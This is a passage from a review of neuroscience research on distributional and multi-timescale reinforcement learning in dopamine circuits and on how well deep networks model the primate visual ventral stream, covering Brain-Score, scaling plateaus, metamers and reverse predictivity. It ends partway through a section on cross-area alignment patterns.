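α⁺(6 − V) = α⁻(V − 2)

With equal rates, V settles at 4, the average reward. If α⁺ is three times α⁻, V settles at 5, and if α⁻ is three times α⁺, it settles at 3. Dabney and colleagues call a predictor optimistic if it settles above the average and pessimistic if it settles below. If the reward were always 4, all three predictors would settle at 4. The spread of the predictions therefore reflects the spread of the rewards.

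If the rewards in training were 2 and 6, a reward of 4 is worse than the optimistic prediction and better than the pessimistic one. It should therefore make some dopamine neurons fire less and others fire more, which the standard theory doesn't predict.

Dabney and colleagues looked for this in existing recordings from mice. In one task, six mice received drops of water in seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, in random order. When the drop was 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 dopamine neurons fired significantly above their baseline and 10 fired significantly below it. These differences were stable, since the drop size at which a neuron switched from below to above baseline, measured in half the trials, predicted its switching point in the other half. Neurons that responded more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones also had higher switching points, as the theory requires. In a second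 task, five mice smelled odours that signalled a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of water. Of 31 neurons, 10 gave optimistic responses to the 50 percent odour and 9 gave pessimistic ones; chance alone would have produced about three of each. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports similar variety among single neurons in monkeys' anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal area.

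Critics explained the same dopamine data in other ways, some without any code for probabilities. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues looked for the reward distribution in the striatum, the main target of dopamine neurons (*An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). Mice learned that some odours always led to 4 microlitres of water and others led to 2 or 6 with equal probability. The average was the same, and the mice licked equally in anticipation of both. Yet activity across nearly 14,000 striatal neurons differed between the two kinds of odour. A decoder trained to tell one fixed odour from one variable odour also did better than chance on another such pair, so the difference wasn't only due to smell.

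Lowet and colleagues then destroyed many of the dopamine neurons that supply one side of the striatum in five mice, before training them. On that side, the difference between fixed and variable odours became weaker, as the distributional theory predicts. The difference between rewarded and unrewarded odours remained, which the older theory, in which dopamine teaches the striatum the average reward, doesn't easily explain. The damage may have been incomplete, or the information may have come from the other side of the brain. Lowet and colleagues also raise the possibility that learning averages doesn't need dopamine.

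They found that the range of possible rewards was represented by two types of striatal cell with different dopamine receptors. D1 cells mostly represented the better outcomes and D2 cells the worse ones. Switching each type on or off with light changed how much the mice licked, and their distributional model predicted these changes better than most of the alternatives they tried.

### Short and long time scales

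A single discount factor also combines a reward's size and delay into one value. If γ is 0.9 per second, a reward of 1 after one second and a reward of 1.37 after four seconds both have a value of 0.9. With a γ of 0.5, their values are 0.50 and 0.09. A system that learns with several discount factors at once can therefore work out both the size of a reward and when it will come.

Masset, Tano and colleagues found such a mixture in mice (*Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, 2025). Four odours signalled water after delays of 0.6 to about 9.4 seconds. Some dopamine neurons responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined slowly as the delay grew. The estimated discount factors of 50 neurons averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21, and the researchers could use the neurons' combined responses to estimate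 when the water was due. They also recorded 43 neurons in a second task, in which the mice moved along a virtual track toward a reward. The discount factors from the two tasks correlated at 0.45, so discount factors seem to be partly a property of the cell.

Differences in discount rate between neurons may explain why people and animals tend to discount hyperbolically, meaning that a reward loses value quickly over the first short delay and more slowly after that. The TD equation makes a reward lose the same fraction of its value at every step, but averaging many neurons with different constant rates gives a curve much like the one for whole animals. However, Masset and colleagues found no relation between the neurons' discount factors and how the mice licked before a reward, so the link to behaviour remains a hypothesis.

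Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, combined the two ideas. Their model learns the joint distribution of reward size and delay, for example that a large reward is likely soon but a small one is more likely later. They could read this distribution from less than half a second of activity in the dopamine neurons of mice, and its predictions of timing correlated with the animals' anticipation. However, the study's supplement lists only 43 identified neurons from six animals.

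*Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) reports that discounting also varies across the rat striatum, with prediction errors in different regions having different time horizons.

### The prefrontal cortex as a learned algorithm

TD learning changes weights gradually, but animals sometimes learn from a single trial. In 1949 Harry Harlow had monkeys choose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. After six trials, he gave them a new pair. After hundreds of pairs, the monkeys had learned how to learn this kind of problem, and they chose correctly nearly every time from the second trial on.

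In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind proposed that dopamine produces this ability by slowly training the prefrontal cortex. Their model is a recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself and so can carry information from one trial to the next. They trained it with reward prediction errors on many versions of a task and then froze its weights. The network still learned new versions quickly, through changes in its activity alone. It solved Harlow's problem much as the monkeys had, and on other tasks it adjusted its learning to how often the rewards changed. Lake and Baroni's later network for invented languages could also learn after its weights were frozen, but it was trained with correct answers instead of rewards.

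Wang and colleagues compared their simulations with published results from monkeys, rodents and people, but did not intervene in a brain to test the idea. Ryoma Hattori and colleagues did so in mice in 2023. The mice chose between two options whose chances of reward kept changing, and over many sessions they got better at following the changes. Blocking changes in the connections of the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex, prevented this long-term improvement. In mice that had already mastered the task, the same blocking left trial-to-trial learning intact, whereas silencing the area's activity impaired their choices. These results fit the model's prediction that slow learning happens in the weights and fast learning in the activity.

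### Learning backwards from reward

All these models run forwards, from a cue to the reward it predicts. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that animals learn in the other direction. Rewards are rare and cues are everywhere, so it may be more efficient to wait for a reward and then look back for its cause. If a light came before 90 percent of rewards but before only 10 percent of randomly chosen moments, it is a likely cause. Bayes' rule then converts this backward association into a forward prediction:

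P(reward | light) = P(light | reward) × P(reward) / P(light)

In this theory, called ANCCR, dopamine signals that an event is a likely cause of something else or that its own cause should be learned, rather than that a prediction was wrong.

The two theories make different predictions about simple cases. Jeong and colleagues gave inexperienced mice sugar water at random times with no cue. The dopamine response grew, as the causal theory predicts, whereas a standard TD model predicts that it will stay the same or shrink as the mice come to expect rewards in that setting.

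Later evidence concerns the speed of learning. In ANCCR, as *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains, the memory of earlier events fades at a rate that depends on the usual time between rewards. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that mice learned from each reward in proportion to the time since the last one. If rewards come ten times less often, mice learn about ten times as much from each, so they learn about as much in an hour with six rewards as in an hour with sixty. In TD models, more pairings in the same time normally bring more learning. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, also reject learning by simple pairing, but in their account learning depends on how much a cue reveals about the timing of the reward.

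Defenders of TD learning have replied with experiments. In 2025 Lechen Qian and colleagues gave mice extra rewards between trials, which made the cue a less distinctive sign of reward. The dopamine response to the cue fell when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when a different cue preceded them. ANCCR predicted a fall in both cases. A TD model could explain the difference if it also represented the time between trials.

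*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) took a more direct approach, stimulating D1 cells in the striatum of mice and measuring the response of the dopamine neurons. If D1 cells carry value, a sudden rise in their activity should produce a positive error. If their activity then stays constant at V, the error should be γV − V, which is slightly negative and becomes more negative as V rises. The dopamine neurons behaved this way, settling below their baseline during long stimulation and falling further when the stimulation was faster. Dopamine release in turn strengthened the D1 cells' responses to the cues that came just before it, completing the loop that TD learning needs. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, described the study as support for the standard model.

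This is strong evidence that the circuit can calculate TD errors, but it doesn't explain why learning depends on the time between rewards. The TD equation doesn't specify the learning rate, so a TD model could make it proportional to that time, though there is no theoretical reason to do so. The growing response to random rewards is harder for a TD model to explain, because it is a change in the dopamine signal itself and not in the speed of learning.

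## Object recognition: networks that predict the visual cortex, 2014 to 2026

Researchers have no equation for object recognition like the short one behind the theory of dopamine, which lets them work out by hand what a neuron should do. A chair casts a different image on the retina whenever it turns, moves or stands in another light, yet people still recognise it at a glance. Since 2014, the best predictions of activity in the brain areas that recognise objects have come from neural networks, at first from networks selected or trained only for object recognition.

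### The visual areas that resisted modelling

In people and monkeys, object recognition depends on the ventral stream, a chain of areas running from the back of the brain into the temporal lobe. It starts with V1, the primary visual cortex, and continues through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, or IT. Neurons in V1 respond to edges at a particular place and angle. By 2014, models built from simple edge detectors could predict V1 neurons' responses to new images fairly well.

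IT was much harder to model. Some IT neurons respond to faces or to chairs across many positions, sizes and poses, and no single template fits a face in all of them. Researchers had tried to build this tolerance into models by hand. The best-known attempt, HMAX, alternates layers that match patterns with layers that keep only the strongest match within a region. It failed to reproduce important features of IT activity, and attempts to fit models directly to the responses of V4 and IT neurons to general images also had limited success.

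### A search for networks that recognise objects

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) first looked for networks that were good at recognising objects, then checked whether those networks resembled the brain.

The test set had 5,760 images of objects from eight categories, including animals, cars, chairs and faces. The objects varied widely in position, size and pose, and appeared on randomly chosen backgrounds that gave no clue to what the objects were. Two macaques saw each image for a tenth of a second while electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4.

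The candidates were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every place in the image. Each had one to three layers and 57 adjustable settings, such as the number of layers and the thresholds of the units. The researchers drew the weights at random, within limits that were also among the settings. Optimising a network therefore meant finding better settings, not correcting each weight as in the training of AlexNet.

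Yamins and colleagues measured how accurately each network categorized images and how well a linear map from its outputs predicted responses to new images at each recording site in the inferior temporal cortex (IT). The two scores correlated at 0.55 among 2,016 networks with random settings and at 0.78 among 2,043 networks from a search for better recognition that used no brain data. The best network from that search predicted IT responses as well as the best from a third group of 1,876, which the researchers had selected for predicting IT. Recognition accuracy tracked how well a network predicted IT much more closely than any single setting did, such as the size of the region a unit responds to.

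They then built a larger network by combining several smaller ones, using images whose objects and backgrounds differed from those in the test images. On the test images it recognised objects about as well as people did, even when position, size and pose varied most. Its top layer explained 48.5 percent of the explainable variance at the median IT site, almost twice as much as the best earlier model. This score is a squared correlation, so the normalised correlation is about 0.70.

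The layer just below the network's top layer predicted V4 best, explaining 51.7 percent of the variance there. The best older model, which was designed to imitate V2, explained 34.1 percent. The search had rewarded only the network's final answers, yet the network's intermediate steps came to resemble an intermediate area of the brain.

Yamins and colleagues tested whether IT neurons simply signal an object's category, in which case any accurate classifier would predict them. They tried to predict the recordings from the correct category labels alone. The labels predicted IT better than chance but significantly worse than the network did, and they explained almost nothing in V4. Perfect accuracy is therefore not enough to predict IT as well as the network does. The layered design also contributes, but it isn't enough by itself, since many networks with that design predicted IT badly.

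### Why the result changed minds

HMAX was based on decades of knowledge about the visual system, and Yamins and colleagues gave it an advantage by training it on the test images. When the objects varied most, it still recognised them less well than a classifier using the V4 recordings, and it predicted IT no better than the V2 model did. The network that predicted IT best also had a layered design inspired by the brain, but Yamins and colleagues had chosen its details by searching for good object recognition. This worked better than designing a model of IT by hand.

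This also changed what counted as an explanation. Researchers had tried to describe the shapes that V4 neurons respond to, for example by their curvature, and hoped to work up from there to IT. Yamins and colleagues instead proposed that V4 neurons respond as they do because IT needs their output to recognise objects. In Marr's terms, this explanation starts with the problem the system solves. It leaves open how evolution and experience produced the solution in monkeys, which did not learn from millions of labelled photographs. It also relies on a network that, like the brain, is hard to understand.

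### A public benchmark

Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018), in *Brain-Score*, turned the comparison into a public benchmark that ranks networks by their similarity to the primate ventral stream. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, describe five of its tests:

| Test | Images | Data |
|---|---|---|
| V1 and V2 | 315 textures | 102 neurons in V1, 103 in V2 |
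| V4 and IT | 2,560 images of objects | 88 electrodes in V4, 168 in IT |
| Behaviour | 240 images of objects | Which objects primates confuse with which |

The first four are tests of neural predictivity. The behavioural test is a form of error-pattern match.

A common test let researchers check whether networks that recognized objects better were also better models of the brain. Schrimpf and colleagues found that this relationship weakened among networks that correctly named more than about 70 percent of the photographs in ImageNet, the collection on which AlexNet trained. In 2019 a fairly small network called CORnet-S led the test's ranking. Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, attributed its success mainly to recurrence, or feedback within the network. Its activity also changed over time much as activity in monkey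 IT does. For a while, these results suggested that copying more of the brain's wiring would produce better models.

### Images designed to drive neurons

A network's good predictions for ordinary photographs might depend on regularities that only photographs have. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) set a harder test in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* by using a network to design new images to control neural activity at chosen sites in V4.

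To design an image, the computer keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels, whereas training adjusts the weights and keeps the image fixed. The computer calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the predicted response of a V4 site, changes the pixels to increase that response, and repeats this many times. The resulting image often looks like nothing in nature. When Bashivan and colleagues showed these images to monkeys, the chosen sites fired more than they did for natural images. The researchers could also control sites in the same population more independently than anyone had before, though they acknowledged that the method was not yet perfect.

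The network's predictions therefore held for images quite unlike those used in the original comparisons, which makes a chance correlation much less likely. But this does not show that the network and V4 work by the same mechanism, because the experiment changed the images the monkey saw without altering V4 itself.

### Larger networks and the plateau

Networks kept getting better at recognition, and the obvious question was whether simply making them larger would also complete the model of the brain. Comparing published networks cannot settle this, because they differ in too many ways at once. Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks from scratch, varying the design, the number of weights and the number of images. They then fitted curves to the results. With C for the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, the curves are:

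neural alignment = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

behavioural alignment = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

Both scores are fractions of the best possible. Putting some amounts of computation into the curves gives:

| Training operations | Neural alignment | Behavioural alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10²¹ | 0.45 | 0.54 |

The neural score levels off at 0.48, less than halfway to a perfect model, while the behavioural score keeps rising. Gokce and Schrimpf suggest that scale alone might be enough to match human behaviour in basic object recognition, but their curve implies that a behavioural score of 0.9 would take about 10³² operations, far more than any training run to date. A small error in the curve's exponent would change that estimate enormously.

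Adding training images improved neural scores more than adding weights did. To get the best score as computation increases, the number of images should grow roughly as the 0.7 power of computation and the number of weights as the 0.3 power. The kind of image also matters, since training on handwritten digits barely improved the scores. Training improved scores most for areas late in the ventral stream and least for V1, partly because some convolutional networks already resembled early visual areas before training.

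The plateau could have been peculiar to one set of recordings or to training with labels. Gokce and Schrimpf found it again in networks that learned without labels. In their larger study of 2026, Gokce and colleagues found it in eight datasets from monkeys and people, covering electrodes, fMRI and recordings from outside the skull. They fitted a more general curve:

S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^(−α)

S is the alignment score, and X is the amount of computation, the number of training images or the number of weights. E is the plateau, and A and α describe how far below it small networks start and how quickly scores approach it as X grows. λ allows for designs that need a lot of training before their scores begin to rise. Networks that the researchers had left out of the fitting, some of them trained on about two billion images, also followed the curves.

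A network's design mattered mainly when it had little training. At that stage, CORnet-S scored well and vision transformers, which have less built-in structure for images, scored poorly. With enough data, the transformers could overtake it. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues found something similar in 2021 when they compared nine designs with human fMRI data (*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*). These results weaken the case that recurrence made CORnet-S more brain-like, since more data could apparently make up for a lack of recurrence. But Gokce and colleagues used still images and mostly ignored the timing of responses, where recurrence should matter most.

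*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found a similarly loose relation between skill and brain alignment. It compared 594 vision models with human fMRI, using a similarity measure that needs no fitted map. Accuracy on ImageNet correlated with alignment at 0.53, accounting for a little over a quarter of the variation. Shen, Zhao and colleagues also report that alignment rose before performance during training, and suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step toward greater ability. That order is weak evidence for their suggestion, because a network might form useful general features early and need longer to turn them into correct labels, even if resembling a brain plays no part.

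The plateau is a reason for caution in using neural scores to estimate how close a system is to human-level AI. Vision networks kept improving after their neural scores stopped rising, so a flat score doesn't mean that progress in AI has stalled. We can also learn little from a rising score about a network that already recognises objects well.

### Is the limit in the networks or in the measurement?

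Training on brain recordings might help where training on photographs no longer does. Gokce and colleagues took networks that could already recognise objects and alternated between training them to label photographs and adjusting their weights to predict recorded brain responses, with the linear map held fixed. One transformer's average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy at labelling fell from 78.3 to 76.9 percent.

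The gains are tiny but seem real. Training on one dataset usually improved predictions for others too, by up to 0.01 or 0.02, even when the recordings came from a different type of scanner or electrode. In most datasets the benefit was still growing when all the available recordings had been used. Convolutional networks hardly benefited, and some got worse.

Changing the map made a bigger difference in some datasets. Gokce and colleagues tried a map that first learns which parts of the network's activity to combine and shares that step across individuals. This raised the score from 0.80 to 0.85 for one set of monkey recordings and from 0.69 to 0.72 for the Natural Scenes Dataset. They also projected that an ordinary linear map with unlimited brain data would score about 0.8 for the Natural Scenes Dataset, above 0.9 for the monkey recordings and 1.0 for four other datasets.

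If those projections are roughly right, existing networks already contain most of the information needed to predict the recordings, and much of the shortfall comes from having too little brain data to extract it. It would then be too pessimistic to conclude from the plateau at 0.48 that the networks explain only half of the visual system. But the projections extend well past the available data.

### Small models of single neurons

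Until recently, models that predicted better were generally bigger and more opaque. In a *Nature* paper of February 2026, Benjamin Cowley and colleagues showed that predicting individual neurons doesn't require a large model. According to Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain*, they first trained a large model directly on recordings from macaque V4. They alternated between training it and collecting new recordings, so that each round could build on what the model had learned. The final large model had 60 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and predicted V4 responses more than 30 percent better than competing models.

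They then compressed it into models with about 12,000 parameters, 5,000 times fewer, and roughly the same accuracy. These are small enough for a person to examine step by step. The compact models for different neurons begin with similar filters, which pick out simple features such as edges and colours, but each model combines these features differently in a later step that the researchers call consolidation. The team traced how one model neuron responds to dots and used this to propose a specific circuit for dot-selective neurons in V4. Cowley suggests that such neurons help primates notice eyes, but this is a guess that the model doesn't test.

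Models of V1 and IT neurons could also be greatly compressed. Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) had already reached a similar conclusion about V1 in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*. They recorded the responses of more than 29,000 neurons in mice, using up to 65,000 natural images. Networks with only two convolutional layers predicted over 70 percent of the variance in these responses, and the second layer could be small if each neuron had its own model. Similar simplifications worked for monkey V1.

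These results suggest that simple models of visual cortex can be accurate, at least for one neuron at a time. None of the compact models can recognise an object such as a chair, because that takes many neurons with different preferences, and a full set of small models might still be large. The compact models were also trained on brain recordings, so they can show how a V4 neuron might detect a dot but not why the visual system needs dot detectors. Networks trained on recognition offer an answer to that kind of question but are much harder to analyse.

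Matthew Smith, one of the paper's co-authors, told Carnegie Mellon University that smaller, interpretable models give researchers hypotheses to test in the lab. For the dot detector, researchers would find the neurons that supply its input, silence them, and check whether its responses change as the model predicts.

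## Where vision networks differ from human vision

Most brain scores come from ordinary photographs or from pictures of whole objects on backgrounds. A cat in a photograph has a cat's outline and fur, and it is more likely to be on a sofa than in the sea, so a network and a person can both recognize it while relying on different features. From 2018 on, researchers tested for this by making images that separate these features.

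### Texture and shape

In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues used software that repaints one picture with the texture of another, producing images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks chose one of 16 labels for each image. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96 percent of the time and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, 22 percent. When ResNet-50 was trained on repainted photographs, in which texture no longer indicated the object, it chose the shape 81 percent of the time. The bias toward texture therefore came largely from the training images.

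Larger models have closed most of this gap. In 2023 a vision transformer with 22 billion weights chose the shape 87 percent of the time. Imagen, an image generator that researchers had adapted to label pictures, chose it 99 percent of the time. The original test may also have been misleading. In 2025 Tom Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of feature at a time instead of setting two against each other, and concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture.

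### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered slightly to fool a network. The method resembles the one Bashivan and colleagues used to design images for V4, but the computer changes each pixel only a little, to raise the network's score for a wrong label. In a well-known example from 2014, a network labeled a picture "panda" and then labeled the altered version "gibbon" with 99 percent confidence, though the two pictures look the same to a person.

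The main defence against images altered to fool a network is adversarial training, which adds such images to the training set with their correct labels. This helps but hasn't solved the problem. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported a record accuracy of 74 percent on small photographs under a standard attack. They estimated that people would reach about 90 percent, because some attacks change what a picture shows. They also estimated that using larger networks alone would not be a practical way to close the gap.

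Small image changes can affect brains too. In 2022 Chong Guo and colleagues found that single neurons in monkey IT are about as easy to disturb with such changes as units in adversarially trained networks. People's recognition is much more stable, and it isn't clear how the brain achieves this with such sensitive neurons. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of subtly altered pictures and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the one altered toward "cat" slightly more often than chance.

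### Model metamers

Adversarial images look unchanged to people but change a network's response. Jenelle Feather and colleagues looked for the opposite, images that look different to people but produce the same response in a network. They called these images model metamers, after metamers, which are colours that look identical but consist of different mixtures of light.

To make a metamer, the computer records a layer's activity for a photograph, say of a dog. It then starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the image produces nearly the same activity in that layer. All later layers depend on that activity, so the network also labels the new image "dog". In their 2023 study, Feather and colleagues asked people to label metamers. Those made from early layers were often recognisable, but most of those from late layers looked like noise or meaningless patterns, and people did little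 better than chance.

Every recognition system has to ignore some differences between images to give the same answer for a dog in sun and a dog in shade. Metamers show that the networks ignored differences that people notice. Other networks often failed to recognise a network's metamers too, which means that much of what each network ignored was specific to it. Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable to people, though still less so than photographs. Networks with much larger training sets, including CLIP, still produced late-layer metamers that people could not recognise. Unlike the preference for texture, this gap had not closed with scale as of 2023.

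### Mistakes on distorted images

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency (κ) to compare networks with people. The errors of different convolutional networks overlapped strongly, but they overlapped with people's errors only a little more than chance would predict. Later networks' errors were more like people's, but comparisons usually pooled mild and severe distortions, and no one knew how much blur was equivalent to a given amount of noise.

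Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put 65 types and levels of image distortion on one scale by measuring how much each lowered people's accuracy. They excluded the most severe distortions, where people were only guessing. On mildly distorted images, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers, even though the transformers were often more accurate. On severely distorted images, the transformers' errors were more human-like. Models trained on both pictures and text were the most consistently human-like, but no model's errors resembled people's nearly as closely as people's errors resembled each other's.

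The models in that comparison are mostly older ones, such as ResNet and CLIP, and none are commercial models from 2026. Four of those commercial models matched people's mistakes on Athreya and Malladi's silhouettes, so the gap in error patterns may be closing for the newest systems, but nobody has tested them on the full range of distortions.

### The case for controlled experiments

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, argued that these failures revealed a flaw in how the field tested its models. Researchers called networks the best models of human vision because they label photographs accurately, predict people's errors and predict brain signals. Bowers and colleagues replied that none of this shows which features produce the predictions. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

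1. In natural images, an object's shape, texture and surroundings go together.
2. A network that represents texture can therefore predict the activity of a brain area that represents shape.
3. So a high score on natural images doesn't show that the two represent the same thing.
4. To find out, researchers must change one feature while holding the others fixed.
5. In experiments of that kind, networks "account for almost no results from psychological research".

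The argument relies on severe tests, which a false claim would probably fail. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) states the minimum requirement that data agreeing with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of finding the claim's flaws.

In a controlled experiment in 2022, Nicholas Baker and James Elder cut silhouettes of animals in two, flipped one half and rejoined the halves, which kept nearly all the local outline but spoiled the overall shape. People found the altered animals much harder to recognise, while the networks' performance hardly changed. A comparison using only intact silhouettes could have missed this difference.

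The journal published 29 commentaries, many of which defended the networks. Several commentators insisted that a model of vision must at least be able to process photographs. Bradley Love and Robert Mok called the older alternatives "toy models" and many laboratory findings "cognitive science trivia". James DiCarlo and colleagues, including developers of Brain-Score, objected that the critics had offered nothing better. Tal Golan and colleagues described networks as a language for stating hypotheses, so that the failure of one network refutes only that network. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, wrote that "today's limitations are often tomorrow's successes" and that a good model should both predict and explain. Spratling (2023), in *Comprehensive assessment methods are key to progress in deep learning*, agreed that both the models and the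 tests were deficient but proposed a different remedy.

In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers and colleagues denied that they wanted to abandon networks. They objected to considering only models that can process photographs. Brain-Score could not test JIM, a 1992 network that recognises only simple line drawings, but JIM explains why people are sensitive to how an object's parts fit together. Golan and colleagues had cited texture bias and adversarial images as failures that led to better networks. Bowers and colleagues pointed out that researchers had discovered both through controlled experiments, not by predicting responses to photographs.

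Love and Mok offered a study by Nicholas Sexton and Love as stronger evidence than correlation. Sexton and Love replaced the activity of a network's layer with a linear transformation of a person's brain activity for the same image. The later layers recognised the object more often than chance, which suggests that the network could use the brain's representation. But accuracy fell from about 80 percent to under 10 percent in one experiment and from about 58 percent to under 2 percent in another. Bowers and colleagues added that even a large effect would not rule out confounds, since a transformation that turns shape into texture could also lead to correct recognition.

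The critics have the better argument about what a brain score proves. Step 2 is enough to show that a network can predict brain responses well while using different features from the brain. But their claim that networks predict well only when the test images resemble the training images is too strong, because Bashivan and colleagues controlled V4 neurons with images unlike any photograph. The critics also acknowledged some successes in controlled experiments. In 2021, for instance, Katherine Storrs and colleagues found that a network trained without labels misjudged the glossiness of surfaces in much the same way as people, while one trained with labels did not. Some of the failures have since become less serious. DiCarlo and colleagues reported that a few networks already matched people on Baker and Elder's silhouettes to within the noise ceiling, and they planned to add that experiment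 to Brain-Score. The two sides agreed more about what to do next than the tone of their exchange suggests.

### More accurate, less aligned

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that the best networks are becoming less like human vision. They compared accuracy on ImageNet photographs with three measures of alignment.

The first measure was Brain-Score's test on IT recordings. Schrimpf and colleagues had already found that the link between accuracy and brain scores weakened above about 70 percent accuracy. With newer networks included, the best scores fell as accuracy rose past that level. At the peak, the best network explained about half the variance in the neurons' responses.

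For the second, they used recordings from monkeys that looked at different places within natural scenes, which map how strongly each part of a picture drives a neuron. They tested hundreds of public networks with a common implementation. Of these, 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. But EVA-02, a 2023 network and one of those four, predicted activity in IT no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

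The third measure compared the parts of an image that people and networks use to recognize an object. In an online game called ClickMe, people highlighted the regions they thought identified the object. Linsley and colleagues correlated maps of these regions with maps of the pixels that most affected each network's decision. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 came closest to people, capturing about half the variance in their maps. More accurate networks matched people much less closely because they used background textures and even watermarks.

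The ClickMe comparison is less direct than it sounds. People marked what they believed was important, which may differ from what their visual systems use. Measuring how sensitive a network's decision is to single pixels is also only one way to describe what the network relies on. The two neural results don't have this weakness.

Gokce and colleagues, who trained their own networks under matched conditions, found that neural scores level off but did not find that they fall. The discrepancy with Linsley and colleagues may arise because the latter compared networks that other people had built for many purposes, which differ in more than size. Among the less accurate networks, higher accuracy and more training data were associated with better alignment, but among the more accurate ones, no feature of design or training explained which ones scored well. It seems safe to conclude that greater accuracy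 no longer improves neural alignment, but the claim that it makes alignment worse is less certain.

A network's answers can apparently become more like people's without its internal activity becoming more like activity in IT. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that human and network recognition decisions, including the errors, have generally become more alike as networks improved. In Gokce and Schrimpf's results, behavioural similarity was still rising after neural similarity had levelled off.

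A network that predicts IT well may still be a poor model of other things the ventral stream does. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 networks group textures as people do, using 5,640 images in 47 classes such as "striped" and "woven". The study described each texture by the correlations between a network's features across the image, used an algorithm to sort the textures into 47 groups, and compared these groups with people's classes. The best network captured about half the available information about the classes. A network's Brain-Score was not significantly correlated with how well its groups matched people's classes, but with only 12 networks the study could have missed a weak or moderate correlation.

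### Predicting the network from the brain

The standard procedure predicts brain activity from network activity, but doesn't test what else the network represents. Suppose the inferior temporal cortex (IT) represents only shape, while a network has some units for shape and others for watermarks. The shape units could predict IT perfectly, and the fitted map would give the watermark units zero weight. The network would get a perfect score even if it used watermarks for half its decisions.

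*Reverse Predictivity*, a study by Sabine Muzellec, Kohitij Kar and colleagues that appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026, therefore turns the procedure round. Instead of predicting the activity y in IT from the activity z of the network's units, it fits

ẑ = Vy + c

and checks the prediction on new images. In the example, IT would predict the shape units well and the watermark units not at all. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and planes, and another 300 in other styles, including outlines and drawings.

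Networks that explained about 50 percent of the variance in IT often contained many units whose responses could not be predicted from IT neurons. Predictions from one monkey's neurons to another's were about equally good in both directions, so this asymmetry does not always appear when two visual systems are compared. Electrodes sample only a small fraction of IT, however, and the unrecorded neurons might carry what the network's unpredictable units represent. The comparison between monkeys makes this less likely, since it has the same limitation, but a network may have many more independent features than a sample of neurons can reveal. In the same study, the number of dimensions in a network's features affected the result.

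Muzellec and Kar (2025) found in *Beyond One-Way Mapping* that the network units best predicted from IT activity were better than the worst-predicted units at accounting for how accurately people and macaques told objects apart. This suggests that only part of a network resembles IT, and that the standard score measures only that part.

*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) generalises the idea. It first identifies the kind of function needed to convert one animal's responses into another's, then allows only that kind of function to convert between the network's responses and the brain's, in both directions. A good model should match an animal's brain under these conversions as well as another member of the species does.

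*Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* reports that networks predicted IT better while monkeys viewed images passively than while they performed a task. This is another mismatch, because networks trained to recognise objects should predict IT best while a monkey is recognising objects. The drop in prediction accuracy during the task was largest for responses 170 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared, when feedback within the brain has had time to act.

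### Patterns across brain areas

A model of V1 should resemble V1 more than it resembles a face-selective area. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) turned this into a test in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, using fMRI recordings of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. They measured how well one person's activity in an area such as V1 matched activity in each visual area of another person's brain. These scores form V1's alignment pattern. They then computed the same scores for a network layer in place of V1 and correlated the two patterns.

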